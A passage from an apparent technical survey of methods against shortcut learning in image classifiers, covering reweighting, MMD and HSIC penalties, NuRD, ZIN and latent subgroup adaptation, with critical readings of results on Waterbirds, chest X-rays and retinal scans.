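The strength $\alpha$ and the bandwidth have to be chosen. Ordinary cross-validation would pick the settings that perform best on held-out data, but using the shortcut improves performance on held-out data from the same source. The penalty can also overfit, since a network can make the two sets of representations match on the training photographs but not on new ones.

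Makar and colleagues therefore select a model in two steps. They first compute each model's weighted MMD on each of five validation folds, use a t-test to check whether its mean differs from zero, and reject every model with a p-value below 0.05. They then choose the best-performing model from those that remain.

Passing the test is weak evidence of independence. With five folds and a two-sided test, a model passes even if its average MMD is as large as the standard deviation across folds, so a model whose MMD varies widely between folds can pass while one with the same average and less variation fails. The procedure also requires the auxiliary label on both the training and validation data.

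### What the theory bounds

To study how well a trained classifier will do on a test distribution $P_t$, Makar and colleagues split the gap between its risk there and its weighted training loss $\hat R^{u}_{P_s}(f)$:

$$R_{P_t}(f)-\hat R^{u}_{P_s}(f)=\underbrace{R_{P_t}(f)-R_{P^{\circ}}(f)}_{\text{structural risk gap}}+\underbrace{R_{P^{\circ}}(f)-\hat R^{u}_{P_s}(f)}_{\text{learning gap}}.$$

The structural gap comes from the change in association and would remain with unlimited data. The learning gap comes from having a finite sample.

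For the structural gap they prove that if the MMD under $P^{\circ}$ is at most $\tau$, then

$$R_{P_t}(f)\le R_{P^{\circ}}(f)+2\tau$$

for every $P_t$ in the family. Moving from $P^{\circ}$ to $P_t$ only shifts weight between the two backgrounds within each class. The risk therefore changes by $\sum_y\beta_y P(y)(R_{0y}-R_{1y})$, where $\beta_y$ is the change in the share of class $y$ with $V=0$ and lies between −1 and 1. A small MMD keeps each $P(y)(R_{0y}-R_{1y})$ within $\tau$, and with two classes the total is at most $2\tau$.

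That step requires the representation to determine the label exactly and $\Omega$ to contain the loss. Without the first condition, opposite dependences in the two classes could cancel and leave the MMD at zero while the losses differ. Real labels rarely meet the first condition exactly. Makar and colleagues break it slightly in their own bird experiments by flipping 1% of the labels.

Their analysis of the learning gap covers linear models, $f(x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the length of $w$ is at most $A$. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on a sample of size $n$:

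$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i f(x_i)\Big],\qquad \epsilon_i=\pm1 \text{ at random.}$$

A function class that can fit random labels well can also fit chance patterns in the training data, so lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the learning gap.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average input with $V=0$ and the average input with $V=1$ under $P^{\circ}$. For a linear model, an MMD of at most $\tau$ implies $|w^{\top}\Delta|\le\tau$, so the penalty limits how much weight the model can put on the direction in which the two backgrounds differ. Let $B_{\perp}$ be the greatest length of an input along that direction, and $B_{\parallel}$ the greatest length of what remains. The complexity is then at most

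$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_{\parallel}^2+B_{\perp}^2}}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ without the penalty,}\qquad \frac{A B_{\parallel}+\tau B_{\perp}/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ with it.}$$

The bound with the penalty is the smaller one when

$$\tau<A\Big[\sqrt{B_{\parallel}^2+B_{\perp}^2}-B_{\parallel}\Big]\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{B_{\perp}}.$$

If $A=1$, $B_{\parallel}=4$ and $B_{\perp}=\lVert\Delta\rVert=3$, the bound is $5/\sqrt n$ without the penalty and $(4+\tau)/\sqrt n$ with it, so the penalty lowers the bound if $\tau<1$. At $\tau=0$, 64 examples with the penalty give the same bound as 100 without it. Makar and colleagues expect the largest gains where the shortcut dominates the input, for example when the background fills most of each picture and looks very different for the two values of $V$. The restriction does not raise the lowest achievable risk under $P^{\circ}$, because the optimal risk-invariant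 predictor satisfies it even at $\tau=0$.

Comparing two upper bounds does not measure the saving, since either bound may lie far above the true complexity. In the example, the bound with the penalty at $\tau=2$ is $6/\sqrt n$, which is larger than the bound without it. Yet the penalised models are a subset of the others, so their true complexity cannot be larger. The comparison does show how the penalty can save examples and when the saving should be large. However, it concerns linear models with a limit on the true MMD, whereas a real network is not linear and training uses only an estimate of the MMD.

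With correlated training data, the bound also depends on the weights. One term grows with the largest weight, and the other with the square root of the average squared weight. In the bird example, the largest weight is 5 and the square root is about 1.67, and the penalty changes neither value.

The method can therefore save whole labelled examples, but every example it does use still needs its auxiliary label.

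### The Waterbirds experiment

Makar and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and repeated the experiment in 20 simulations, each with new data splits and new pairings of bird and background. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen waterbird higher than a randomly chosen landbird, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

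In one setting, bird and background were independent in training, so every weight was about 1 and only the penalty could affect the results. All the models still performed well when the association changed at test time, as the causal argument predicts. Those with the MMD penalty had higher AUROC than the rest, including on test data like the training data. In the other setting, bird and background agreed 90% of the time in training. The full method did best, particularly on test sets far from the training association, and weighting alone was the best of the methods without an MMD penalty.

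Removing one component at a time showed that most of the improvement came from using the weighted MMD in training, and that the two-step selection improved the results further. Models that strictly enforced the penalty but used no weights were fairly robust but inaccurate, as the bias result implies.

The independent setting directly tests sample efficiency, but its result is fragile. Makar and colleagues had picked 200 land and 300 water scenes that were easy to tell apart and made thousands of variants of them. When they used the full set of backgrounds, many of them ambiguous, no method was clearly best in that setting. This fits the theory, since noisy backgrounds make $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ small relative to $B_{\perp}$, but the gain may therefore not appear in ordinary photographs. They also did not vary the number of training images, so the higher AUROC at one sample size is consistent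 with needing fewer examples but does not show how many fewer.

### The chest X-ray experiment

The second test used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The task was to distinguish scans showing pneumonia from scans with no findings, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training sample, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, or 30% of patients overall. Women without pneumonia made up 2.5% of the sample, and each got a weight of 7. The "no shift" test data had the same association between sex and pneumonia, while in the "shift" data pneumonia was equally common in both sexes. The figures are average AUROCs over five simulations, with standard errors in brackets.

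| Method | Shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Conditional MMD penalty, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.05) |
| Marginal MMD penalty, no weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights only | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Plain training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |

The method's 0.13 lead over plain training under shift probably overstates its benefit. A classifier that identified the patient's sex perfectly and used nothing else would score about 0.86 on the no-shift data, where plain training reached only 0.71. The plain networks had not even made full use of the shortcut, which suggests that they were poorly trained. Weighting alone is a better comparison, and the method leads it by 0.06, about three standard errors. Its lead over the conditional penalty is 0.04, less than two standard errors.

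A classifier that ignored sex would have the same AUROC on both test sets. The full method's AUROC still fell by 0.10 under shift, so some dependence on sex remained. With the conditional penalty it fell by only 0.02, but accuracy was already lower before the shift. Makar and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of estimating that penalty on small batches.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

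At about the same time, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a very similar method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They call the shortcut variable a nuisance, $z$. NuRD first produces data in which the label and nuisance are independent, then trains a classifier on those data with a penalty on dependence.

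In the main version, the first step weights each example by $p(y)/p(y\mid z)$, which is the same weight as $u(y,v)$ in different notation. Makar and colleagues can compute it by counting four groups, while Puli and colleagues train a model to predict the label from the nuisance and take $p(y\mid z)$ from that. The nuisance can therefore have far too many values to count, as a strip of pixels does. To keep the model from memorising labels, Puli and colleagues compute each example's weight with a model fitted to other examples.

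This makes a large difference to annotation. In the bird experiment, the nuisance is the border of the photograph, which is everything outside the central 196 × 196 of 224 × 224 pixels. A program can extract this border from every image, so nobody has to label the backgrounds. The user must still know that the border contains the shortcut and be confident that it does not show the bird.

The second step also drops Makar and colleagues' assumption that some function recovers the intended feature exactly from the input. Puli and colleagues allow inputs that mix label and nuisance. Suppose the input consists of two noisy measurements, one of $y-z$ and one of $y+z$. When $y$ and $z$ are independent, $y-z$ on its own helps predict $y$. But if $z$ becomes about twice $y$, then $y-z$ is about $-y$ and the relationship is reversed. A classifier that is optimal under $P^{\circ}$ can therefore do worse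 under another distribution than one that ignores the input. The sum of the two measurements avoids this problem because $z$ cancels.

Puli and colleagues rule out such mixtures by requiring that, under $P^{\circ}$, the nuisance gives no further information about the label once the representation $r(x)$ is known. They prove that, on every distribution in the family, a classifier built on any such representation does at least as well as one that ignores the input. Among these representations, the most informative one performs best on every distribution in the family.

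In practice they impose a somewhat stronger condition, because training on the original one could get stuck at representations that held only the nuisance. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid r(x))\big]-\lambda\,I\big([y,r(x)];z\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence, and both terms refer to the weighted data. If label and representation are jointly independent of the nuisance, the representation is also independent of it within each class. The penalty thus delivers the stronger of the two constraints in the causal model without splitting batches by class, and the representation need not determine the label. The price is a second network, which estimates the mutual information and has to be retrained throughout.

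Puli and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with balanced classes and an association that reversed at test time.

| Data | ERM | NuRD with weights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 90% matched to a colour | 10% | 75% | 75%, the best possible without colour |
| Birds, 90% matched to the background | 66% | 83% | 90%, trained without the association |
| Chest X-rays, 90% matched to the hospital collection | 37% | 61% | 50%, guessing |

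The X-ray task mixed two collections, with most of the pneumonia cases from one and most of the healthy cases from the other. The nuisance was a four-pixel border around images of 32 × 32 pixels. When the association between collection and diagnosis changed at test time, NuRD's accuracy was 61%, which is too low to be useful in a clinic, but ERM did much worse than guessing. On data like the training data, NuRD's accuracy was 75% against 89% for ERM, so its robustness comes with lower accuracy if the association persists.

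Another version of the first step generates new images for random pairs of label and nuisance. It worked on the digits, with 68% accuracy, but reached only 41% on the X-rays. On the birds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Puli and colleagues compared NuRD only with ERM in these tests, because they judged that the other methods could not handle a nuisance with so many values. The results therefore do not show whether NuRD beats the method of Makar and colleagues where both apply.

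### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Because weighting is simple, the penalty is worth adding only if it improves on weighting alone. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared the two approaches separately and together. Their networks split the representation into one part that predicts the disease and another that predicts the shortcut, and a penalty discourages dependence between the parts. They rebalanced the data by drawing rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often, which serves the same purpose as weighting. Disease and shortcut agreed in 95% of training cases.

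The table gives AUROC (%) on test data with the association reversed. The two tasks are finding fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with sex as the shortcut, and finding deposits in retinal scans, with an artificial filter pattern as the shortcut. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the disease part of the representation, where 50% is chance.

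| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 90 | 67% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85 | 98 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 85 | 97 | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 84 | 97 | 50% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding a penalty gained one more point, which is well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, the distance correlation penalty added eight points. The penalties also removed information about sex that rebalancing had left in the representation, even where AUROC hardly changed. Removing it could matter if the association became more extreme than in these tests, or if someone reused the representation for another task.

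The distance correlation penalty barely helped on the X-rays without rebalancing, which supports the claim that a penalty needs weights. The mutual information penalty is a counterexample, since it reached 85 on its own, but it took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

Müller and Berens found that an MMD penalty was among the weakest methods, scoring 49 on the X-rays when used alone and 77 with rebalancing. This result has little bearing on the method of Makar and colleagues, who use the MMD to compare the representations of two sets of patients, whereas Müller and Berens apply it to two parts of the same representation. Two parts can have identical distributions and still be completely dependent, as when one is a copy of the other. Something like this may have happened on a handwritten-digit task where stroke thickness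 was the shortcut. With the MMD and rebalancing together, thickness could be predicted from the digit part of the representation with 98% accuracy, compared with 80% under ERM.

The conditional penalty has improved since 2022. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) use a conditional form of distance correlation to make the prediction independent of the shortcut given the label. Computing this directly requires a table with $n^3$ entries for a batch of $n$ examples, or 16.8 million for a batch of 256. They rearrange the calculation so that memory grows only with $n^2$, which is about 65,000 entries for the same batch. Their method also handles continuous labels and shortcuts, such as age, which an MMD between two groups does not. They report that it matched or beat existing methods on six datasets. If that holds up more widely, the conditional penalty's weak results in 2022 were due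 to how Makar and colleagues estimated it, not to the constraint itself.

How strong to make a penalty has remained largely a matter of trial and error. Makar and colleagues searched over strengths of $10^3$, $10^5$ and $10^7$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, borrow the mathematics of phase transitions in magnets to predict what happens as the strength grows. They study penalties on differences between training environments. In a model with a single feature, some penalties, including the MMD, remove the feature completely at a finite strength

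$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ how much it varies between environments, and $\mu$ the strength of the ordinary penalty on large parameters. Other penalties only shrink the feature gradually and never remove it entirely.

With $\mu=0.1$, a shortcut with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$ disappears at a strength of 2.4, while a stable feature with $a=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.1$ survives up to 15. Any strength between those values keeps the stable feature and drops the shortcut, although the shortcut is the better predictor. If the two values of the auxiliary label serve as environments, the formula gives another reason to use the weights. Under $P^{\circ}$ the intended feature does not vary with the background, so its $\gamma$ is zero and no strength removes it. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions only in small controlled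 models, including one built on handwritten digits, so large networks may behave differently.

These methods do not help when the training data contain no examples that go against the shortcut. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, note that medical data pooled from several hospitals may contain none. Their method needs neither such examples nor shortcut labels. It adds noise to the parts of the representation that correlate most strongly with the class label, so the classifier learns to rely on them less. Instead of using an auxiliary label, it assumes that the shortcut correlates with the class label more strongly than the intended feature does. If the intended feature correlates more strongly, the noise falls mainly on that feature.

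The weights and penalties also act only on the shortcut that the auxiliary label records. Müller and Berens point to a widely used set of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source. Models trained on it could use text markers, annotations or the edges of the image, and a model that can no longer use one cue may switch to another. Labelling the position of the text markers would therefore leave the other cues in place. Labelling the source of each scan would cover all of them, but only if someone recognised that the source was what needed labelling.

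## When it is not known which variable marks the shortcut

A hospital may store the site, date, scanner and patient's age with every X-ray, while nobody knows which of these a classifier will rely on. The weights and penalties described so far require someone to name the variable first. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that an algorithm cannot identify the shortcut from the inputs and class labels alone without further assumptions, and they work out what kind of metadata would make it possible.

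### Two processes that produce the same data

In their example, the label $Y$ and the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are binary, and the data come in equal parts from two environments. An environment is a part of the data, such as one hospital's scans, within which each feature's association with the label is constant.

Two different processes could have produced these data. In process A, a coin flip sets $X_1$, the label copies $X_1$ 75% of the time, and $X_2$ copies the label at a rate that depends on the environment. In process B, a coin flip sets $X_2$, the label copies $X_2$ 85% of the time, and $X_1$ copies the label at a rate that depends on the environment.

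| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ agrees with the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| $X_2$ agrees with the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Shortcut | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |

Once the environments are pooled, $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of examples and $X_2$ in 85%, whichever process generated the data. Their errors are independent, so both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The processes therefore produce identical pooled data, which cannot be used to identify the shortcut. Knowing which environment each example came from would be enough to tell which feature was stable.

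Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any such dataset. If $x_v$ is the stable feature and $x_s$ the shortcut, the joint distribution can be factorised in two ways:

$$P(x_v)\,P(y\mid x_v)\,P(x_s\mid y,x_v)=P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s).$$

The probabilities are the same whether $x_v$ produces the label, as on the left side, or $x_s$ produces it, as on the right.

They also built both cases with coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape has a stable association with the label and its colour is the shortcut. In the other, the roles are reversed. In both datasets, colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, and the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data.

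| Method | Extra information | Test accuracy, colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy, shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | Which feature is stable | 72.1% | 85.0% |

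Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, much as *Just Train Twice* does. EIIL uses an ERM model to divide the data into environments, then looks for a predictor that is stable across them. It does well when colour is the shortcut, but only because it assumes that the ERM model relies on the shortcut. When colour is the feature to keep, EIIL still removes it. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. It works in both cases because it has the environment labels.

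A method without side information may still work in practice, but input-label pairs cannot confirm the assumption that it relies on.

### What the extra variable has to satisfy

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, replaces the environment labels with an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as when or where each example was recorded. A function $\rho(Z)$ sorts the examples into environments. The conditional entropy of the label given $A$, written $H(Y\mid A)$, is the lowest average logistic loss that any classifier using $A$ can reach. Two conditions make the stable features identifiable.

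1. For every function $\rho$, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, $Z$ gives no further information about the label, however it divides the data.
2. For every shortcut feature $X_s^k$ there is some $\rho$ for which $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))$ is at least a positive constant. Some division by $Z$ must show that the association with the label changes.

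Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If condition 1 fails, the method discards some stable features, and if condition 2 fails, it keeps some shortcuts. The proofs cover selecting among given features and, with further assumptions, linear transformations of them, but not a deep network that learns its own features from pixels.

Condition 1 rules out any variable that directly affects the label or results from it. It also rules out using the class label $Y$ as an input to $\rho$. With that input, $\rho$ could put all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds in the other, and then every feature would look unstable.

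The label that Makar and colleagues would use is usually a bad choice of $Z$. If we divide Waterbirds by background, waterbirds make up most of the photographs on water and very few of those on land. A classifier that looks only at the bird could therefore predict better by favouring "waterbird" in the first environment and "landbird" in the second. ZIN would treat the bird's appearance as unstable, unless appearance fully determined the label. The year of the photograph might work better, provided that waterbirds appeared on land more often in some years than in others and the year gave no information about the type of bird beyond what its appearance gives. In an anti-causal problem, this second condition would normally require each class to be equally common in every year.

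### Dividing the data to expose the shortcut

ZIN trains a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $f_\omega$ on top of it. For each example, $\rho(Z)$ gives $K$ weights that sum to one, which assign the example partly or wholly to each of $K$ environments. Let $\mathcal R(\omega,\Phi)$ be the ordinary training loss and $\mathcal R_{k}(\omega,\Phi)$ the part of it that falls in environment $k$. The objective is

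$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ \mathcal R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathcal R_{k}(\omega,\Phi)-\mathcal R_{k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Each $\omega_k$ is a separate classifier for one environment. If it has a lower loss there than the shared classifier, the representation contains something whose association with the label differs between environments, and the penalty is positive. The maximisation over $\rho$ searches for the division of the data with the largest penalty, and the predictor is trained to keep the penalty small even for that division.

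Process A shows how strong the penalty may have to be. With both features, the lowest loss is 0.511 bits, and knowing the environment would reduce it by only 0.012 bits. With $X_1$ alone, the lowest loss is 0.811 bits, and knowing the environment would not reduce it. The objective is therefore lower with $X_1$ alone only if $\lambda$ is larger than about 24. The less the association varies with $Z$, the larger $\lambda$ has to be.

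The maximisation is hard to do exactly, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. They replace the gap between classifiers with the squared gradient of each environment's loss, and they train in two stages. First, the predictor minimises the ordinary loss while $\rho$ maximises the penalty. Then they fix $\rho$ and train the predictor with the penalty. The environments therefore come from a predictor trained without any penalty, a weakness ZIN shares with EIIL. Unlike EIIL, ZIN can divide the data only by $Z$.

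### Evidence for ZIN

A simulation shows how much the choice of $Z$ affects accuracy. Each example has two coordinates, and the shortcut's reliability changes along only one. The stable feature predicts the label 80% of the time, so a classifier that ignores the shortcut can reach at most 80% accuracy. The table gives the mean and the lowest accuracy over four test sets with different associations.

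| What the division can depend on | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With the irrelevant coordinate, ZIN did no better than ERM, whose lowest accuracy was 16.6%. Adding an extra coordinate to the useful one did no harm. This supports Lin and colleagues' advice to supply as many variables as possible, as long as each satisfies condition 1.

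Performance on real data was less uniform. In a house-price task, the researchers trained on houses built up to 1950, tested on newer ones, and used the year of construction as $Z$. The worst mean squared error was 0.48 with ZIN, 0.67 with ERM, and 0.68 with IRM, for which the researchers manually split the training data by decade.

In a satellite task, models trained on other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, while ZIN reached 62.5% with climate variables as $Z$ and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from climate to a violation of condition 1, because climate directly helps predict land cover. EIIL, which uses no side information, reached 64.8%, so its assumption may have held here.

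The third task was to recognise smiling faces in CelebA photographs, with sex as the shortcut. ZIN received annotations such as "young", "eyeglasses" and "high cheekbones", but not the sex label.

| Method | Auxiliary labels | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| ZIN | One other attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four other attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven other attributes | 67.3% |
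| Group DRO | Sex | 58.1% |
| IRM | Sex | 75.0% |

ZIN recovered much of the benefit of the missing label, but it used seven annotations per photograph, which is more work than labelling sex alone. Some of these attributes may also break condition 1. Smiling raises the cheeks, so "high cheekbones" is plausibly partly an effect of smiling. The method saves work when $Z$ is a timestamp or location that a device has already recorded.

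### Picking the shortcuts out of many labels

In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022), Zheng and Makar study the case where the metadata do include labels for the shortcuts themselves, mixed with irrelevant ones. They keep the anti-causal graph of Makar and colleagues but divide the auxiliary labels into $V^p$, which affect the input directly and are correlated with the target, and $V^c$, which have no direct effect on the input.

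Their example is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. Camera quality and the patient's sex both affect the picture, so they belong to $V^p$ if they are correlated with the diagnosis. Kidney disease often accompanies retinopathy but does not change how the retina looks, so it belongs to $V^c$. A classifier can't detect kidney disease from the image except through the retinopathy, so there is no need to protect against it.

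Only $V^p$ matters for robustness. If the data are reweighted so that $Y$ is independent of $V^p$, the best classifier depends only on the intended feature $X^{*}$, even if $Y$ still depends on the other labels. Reweighting on $V^p$ alone also weakens the overlap requirement. With 12 binary labels there are up to 4,096 combinations, and each one that occurs in the data would have to occur with both classes. If only two of the labels mark shortcuts, there are at most four such combinations. The smaller set also gives more stable weights, because fewer examples fall in very rare combinations.

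To find $V^p$, Zheng and Makar test each label $V^i$ while holding the other auxiliary labels, $V^{-i}$, fixed:

$$Y\perp V^i\mid V^{-i}\ \Rightarrow\ V^i\notin V^p,\qquad X\not\perp V^i\mid Y,V^{-i}\ \Leftrightarrow\ V^i\in V^p.$$

The test on the left removes labels that have no association with the target once the other labels are known. Cervical cancer, for example, may be correlated with retinopathy only because both are correlated with sex, so it is removed when sex is held fixed. The test on the right checks whether the image contains information about the label beyond what the diagnosis and the other labels explain. Kidney disease can pass the left test but fail the right one. In theory the right test would be enough, but the left test is easier to run and leaves fewer labels to check against the images.

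Independence tests lose power as the number of variables grows, so they are difficult to use on an image $X$, which has tens of thousands of pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network $s(X)$ on half of the data to predict all the remaining auxiliary labels from the image. On the other half, they run the independence tests on $s(X)$ instead of $X$. If the image shows whether the camera left an artefact, $s(X)$, which is only a handful of numbers, should show it too.

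This substitution is valid if the network can represent a function that predicts every shortcut label perfectly from the image. For binary labels, the error only has to be smaller than the smallest group's share of the examples. In the original Waterbirds data, this means recognising the background with less than 1.2% error, which ambiguous scenes could make difficult.

The tests are kernel-based and can detect non-linear dependence. Zheng and Makar reject independence only when the p-value is below 0.001, to account for testing many labels. This strict threshold keeps out irrelevant labels but makes it easier to miss a weak shortcut. Missing a shortcut is the worse mistake because it leaves the model unprotected against that shortcut, while including an unnecessary label makes the weights noisier. Zheng and Makar argue that small errors in the selected set should do only mild damage, but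 leave the analysis to future work.

### Weights and a penalty for several labels

Counting groups to compute the weights does not work for continuous labels, and it works badly for many labels at once. Zheng and Makar use permutation weighting instead. They make a copy of the data, shuffle the target labels in it, and train a classifier to tell the shuffled copy from the original using only $y$ and $v^p$. If $\eta(v^p,y)$ is the predicted probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, its weight is

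$$u=\frac{\eta(v^p,y)}{1-\eta(v^p,y)}\approx\frac{P_s(y)\,P_s(v^p)}{P_s(y,v^p)}.$$

Shuffling breaks the association between target and shortcuts, so each pair occurs in the copy as often as it would if they were independent. In the earlier example, where birds and backgrounds match 90% of the time, waterbirds on land are 5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled copy. The classifier should therefore give them a probability of $25/30$ of coming from the shuffled copy, which makes their weight 5, the same as by counting.

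The maximum mean discrepancy compares two groups, so it also needs replacing. Zheng and Makar use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of examples, one kernel measures how similar their representations are and another measures how similar their auxiliary labels are. If pairs with similar labels also tend to have similar representations, the HSIC is positive, and with suitable kernels it is zero only when representation and labels are independent. The network minimises

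$$\sum_i \tilde u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}^{\,u}\big(\phi(X),V^p\big),$$

where $\tilde u_i$ are the weights scaled to sum to one. As with the MMD penalty, the HSIC uses the weighted data.

Model selection again has two steps. Zheng and Makar shuffle the auxiliary labels of the validation set 100 times and reject any model whose HSIC on the real labels exceeds the 99.9th percentile of its values on the shuffled labels. They then choose the best-performing model from the rest. With only 100 shuffles, that percentile is close to the largest of the 100 values, so the test is less precise than its nominal level of 0.001 implies.

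### Tests on birds and retinas

For the bird experiment, Zheng and Makar created a version of Waterbirds with 12 auxiliary labels. One recorded the background, which matched the type of bird in about 75% of training images. Another recorded small black patches that imitated a camera fault, which matched the type of bird in about 65%. The other ten affected the type of bird but had no separate effect on the image.

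Using $s(X)$, the tests identified both true shortcuts in all 10 simulations. With the raw image, they identified both in only one simulation and just one of the two in the other nine. The full method had the highest AUROC when both associations were reversed at test time, and was about as good as the best alternatives on data like the training data. Applying the weights and penalty to all 12 labels was less robust, as expected from the argument about overlap.

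These were favourable conditions for the tests. The ten irrelevant labels were constructed to have no direct effect on the image, and a black patch is easy for a network to detect. Real hospital records contain labels that are correlated with one another and affect an image slightly, and the experiment does not show how well the selection would work with such labels.

The retinopathy experiment used real eye photographs with five grades of disease. Its only auxiliary label again marked added black patches, so the experiment tested the weights and penalty but not the selection of labels. Patches appeared in 90% of the healthy training images and 10% of the diseased ones. The table gives mean AUROC over 10 simulations, with standard errors in brackets.

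| Method | Association reversed | No association | Same as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 (0.009) | 0.82 (0.003) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights only | 0.68 (0.015) | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights and HSIC penalty | 0.72 (0.026) | 0.83 (0.007) | 0.91 (0.007) |

Under the largest shift, the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 is only about one standard error, although Zheng and Makar describe the method as vastly better there. The method's AUROC was also 0.19 lower when the association was reversed than on data like the training data, so it still relied heavily on the patches.

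The method does not require the developer to identify which variable is the shortcut, but every training example needs a value for every candidate variable, and the candidates must include the true shortcuts.

### When nobody recorded the subgroup

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) addresses a case where the important variable, $U$, is missing from the records. For example, $U$ might be income, with two hospitals serving the same income groups in different proportions. Income would then affect both the patients' records and their diagnoses, though neither hospital records it.

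They use two other variables from the first hospital. A proxy $W$ is a noisy indication of $U$, such as the region where a patient lives. A concept $C$ is a summary through which the raw record $X$ is related to the diagnosis, such as a doctor's note on whether an infection has spread. The second hospital has to supply only unlabelled records. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions at the first and second hospitals, the best predictor for the second is

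$$q(Y\mid X)\ \propto\ \sum_i p(Y\mid X,U=i)\;p(U=i\mid X)\;\frac{q(U=i)}{p(U=i)}.$$

The concept and proxy make it possible to recover the terms involving the unobserved $U$, up to the naming of the subgroups. The unlabelled records then show how common each subgroup is at the second hospital. This method adapts the predictor to one target, whereas the methods above look for a predictor with the same risk everywhere. Adapting to a new target requires only new unlabelled data.

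Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested it in a simulation where one subgroup grew from 10% of the population to 90%. AUROC on the target was 0.686 for ERM, 0.813 for their method and 0.917 for the same adjustment with $U$ observed. A version of the model that ignored the special roles of $C$ and $W$ scored 0.673, so those roles account for the gain. They also require strong assumptions. Given $U$, the proxy $W$ must be independent of everything else, and given $U$ and the concept $C$, the raw record must add no information about the label. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions normally can't be tested because $U$ is unobserved.

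### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another that no variable records. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite photographs. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. They vary independently within each class, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of images.

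The table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, compared with accuracy on data like the training data.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
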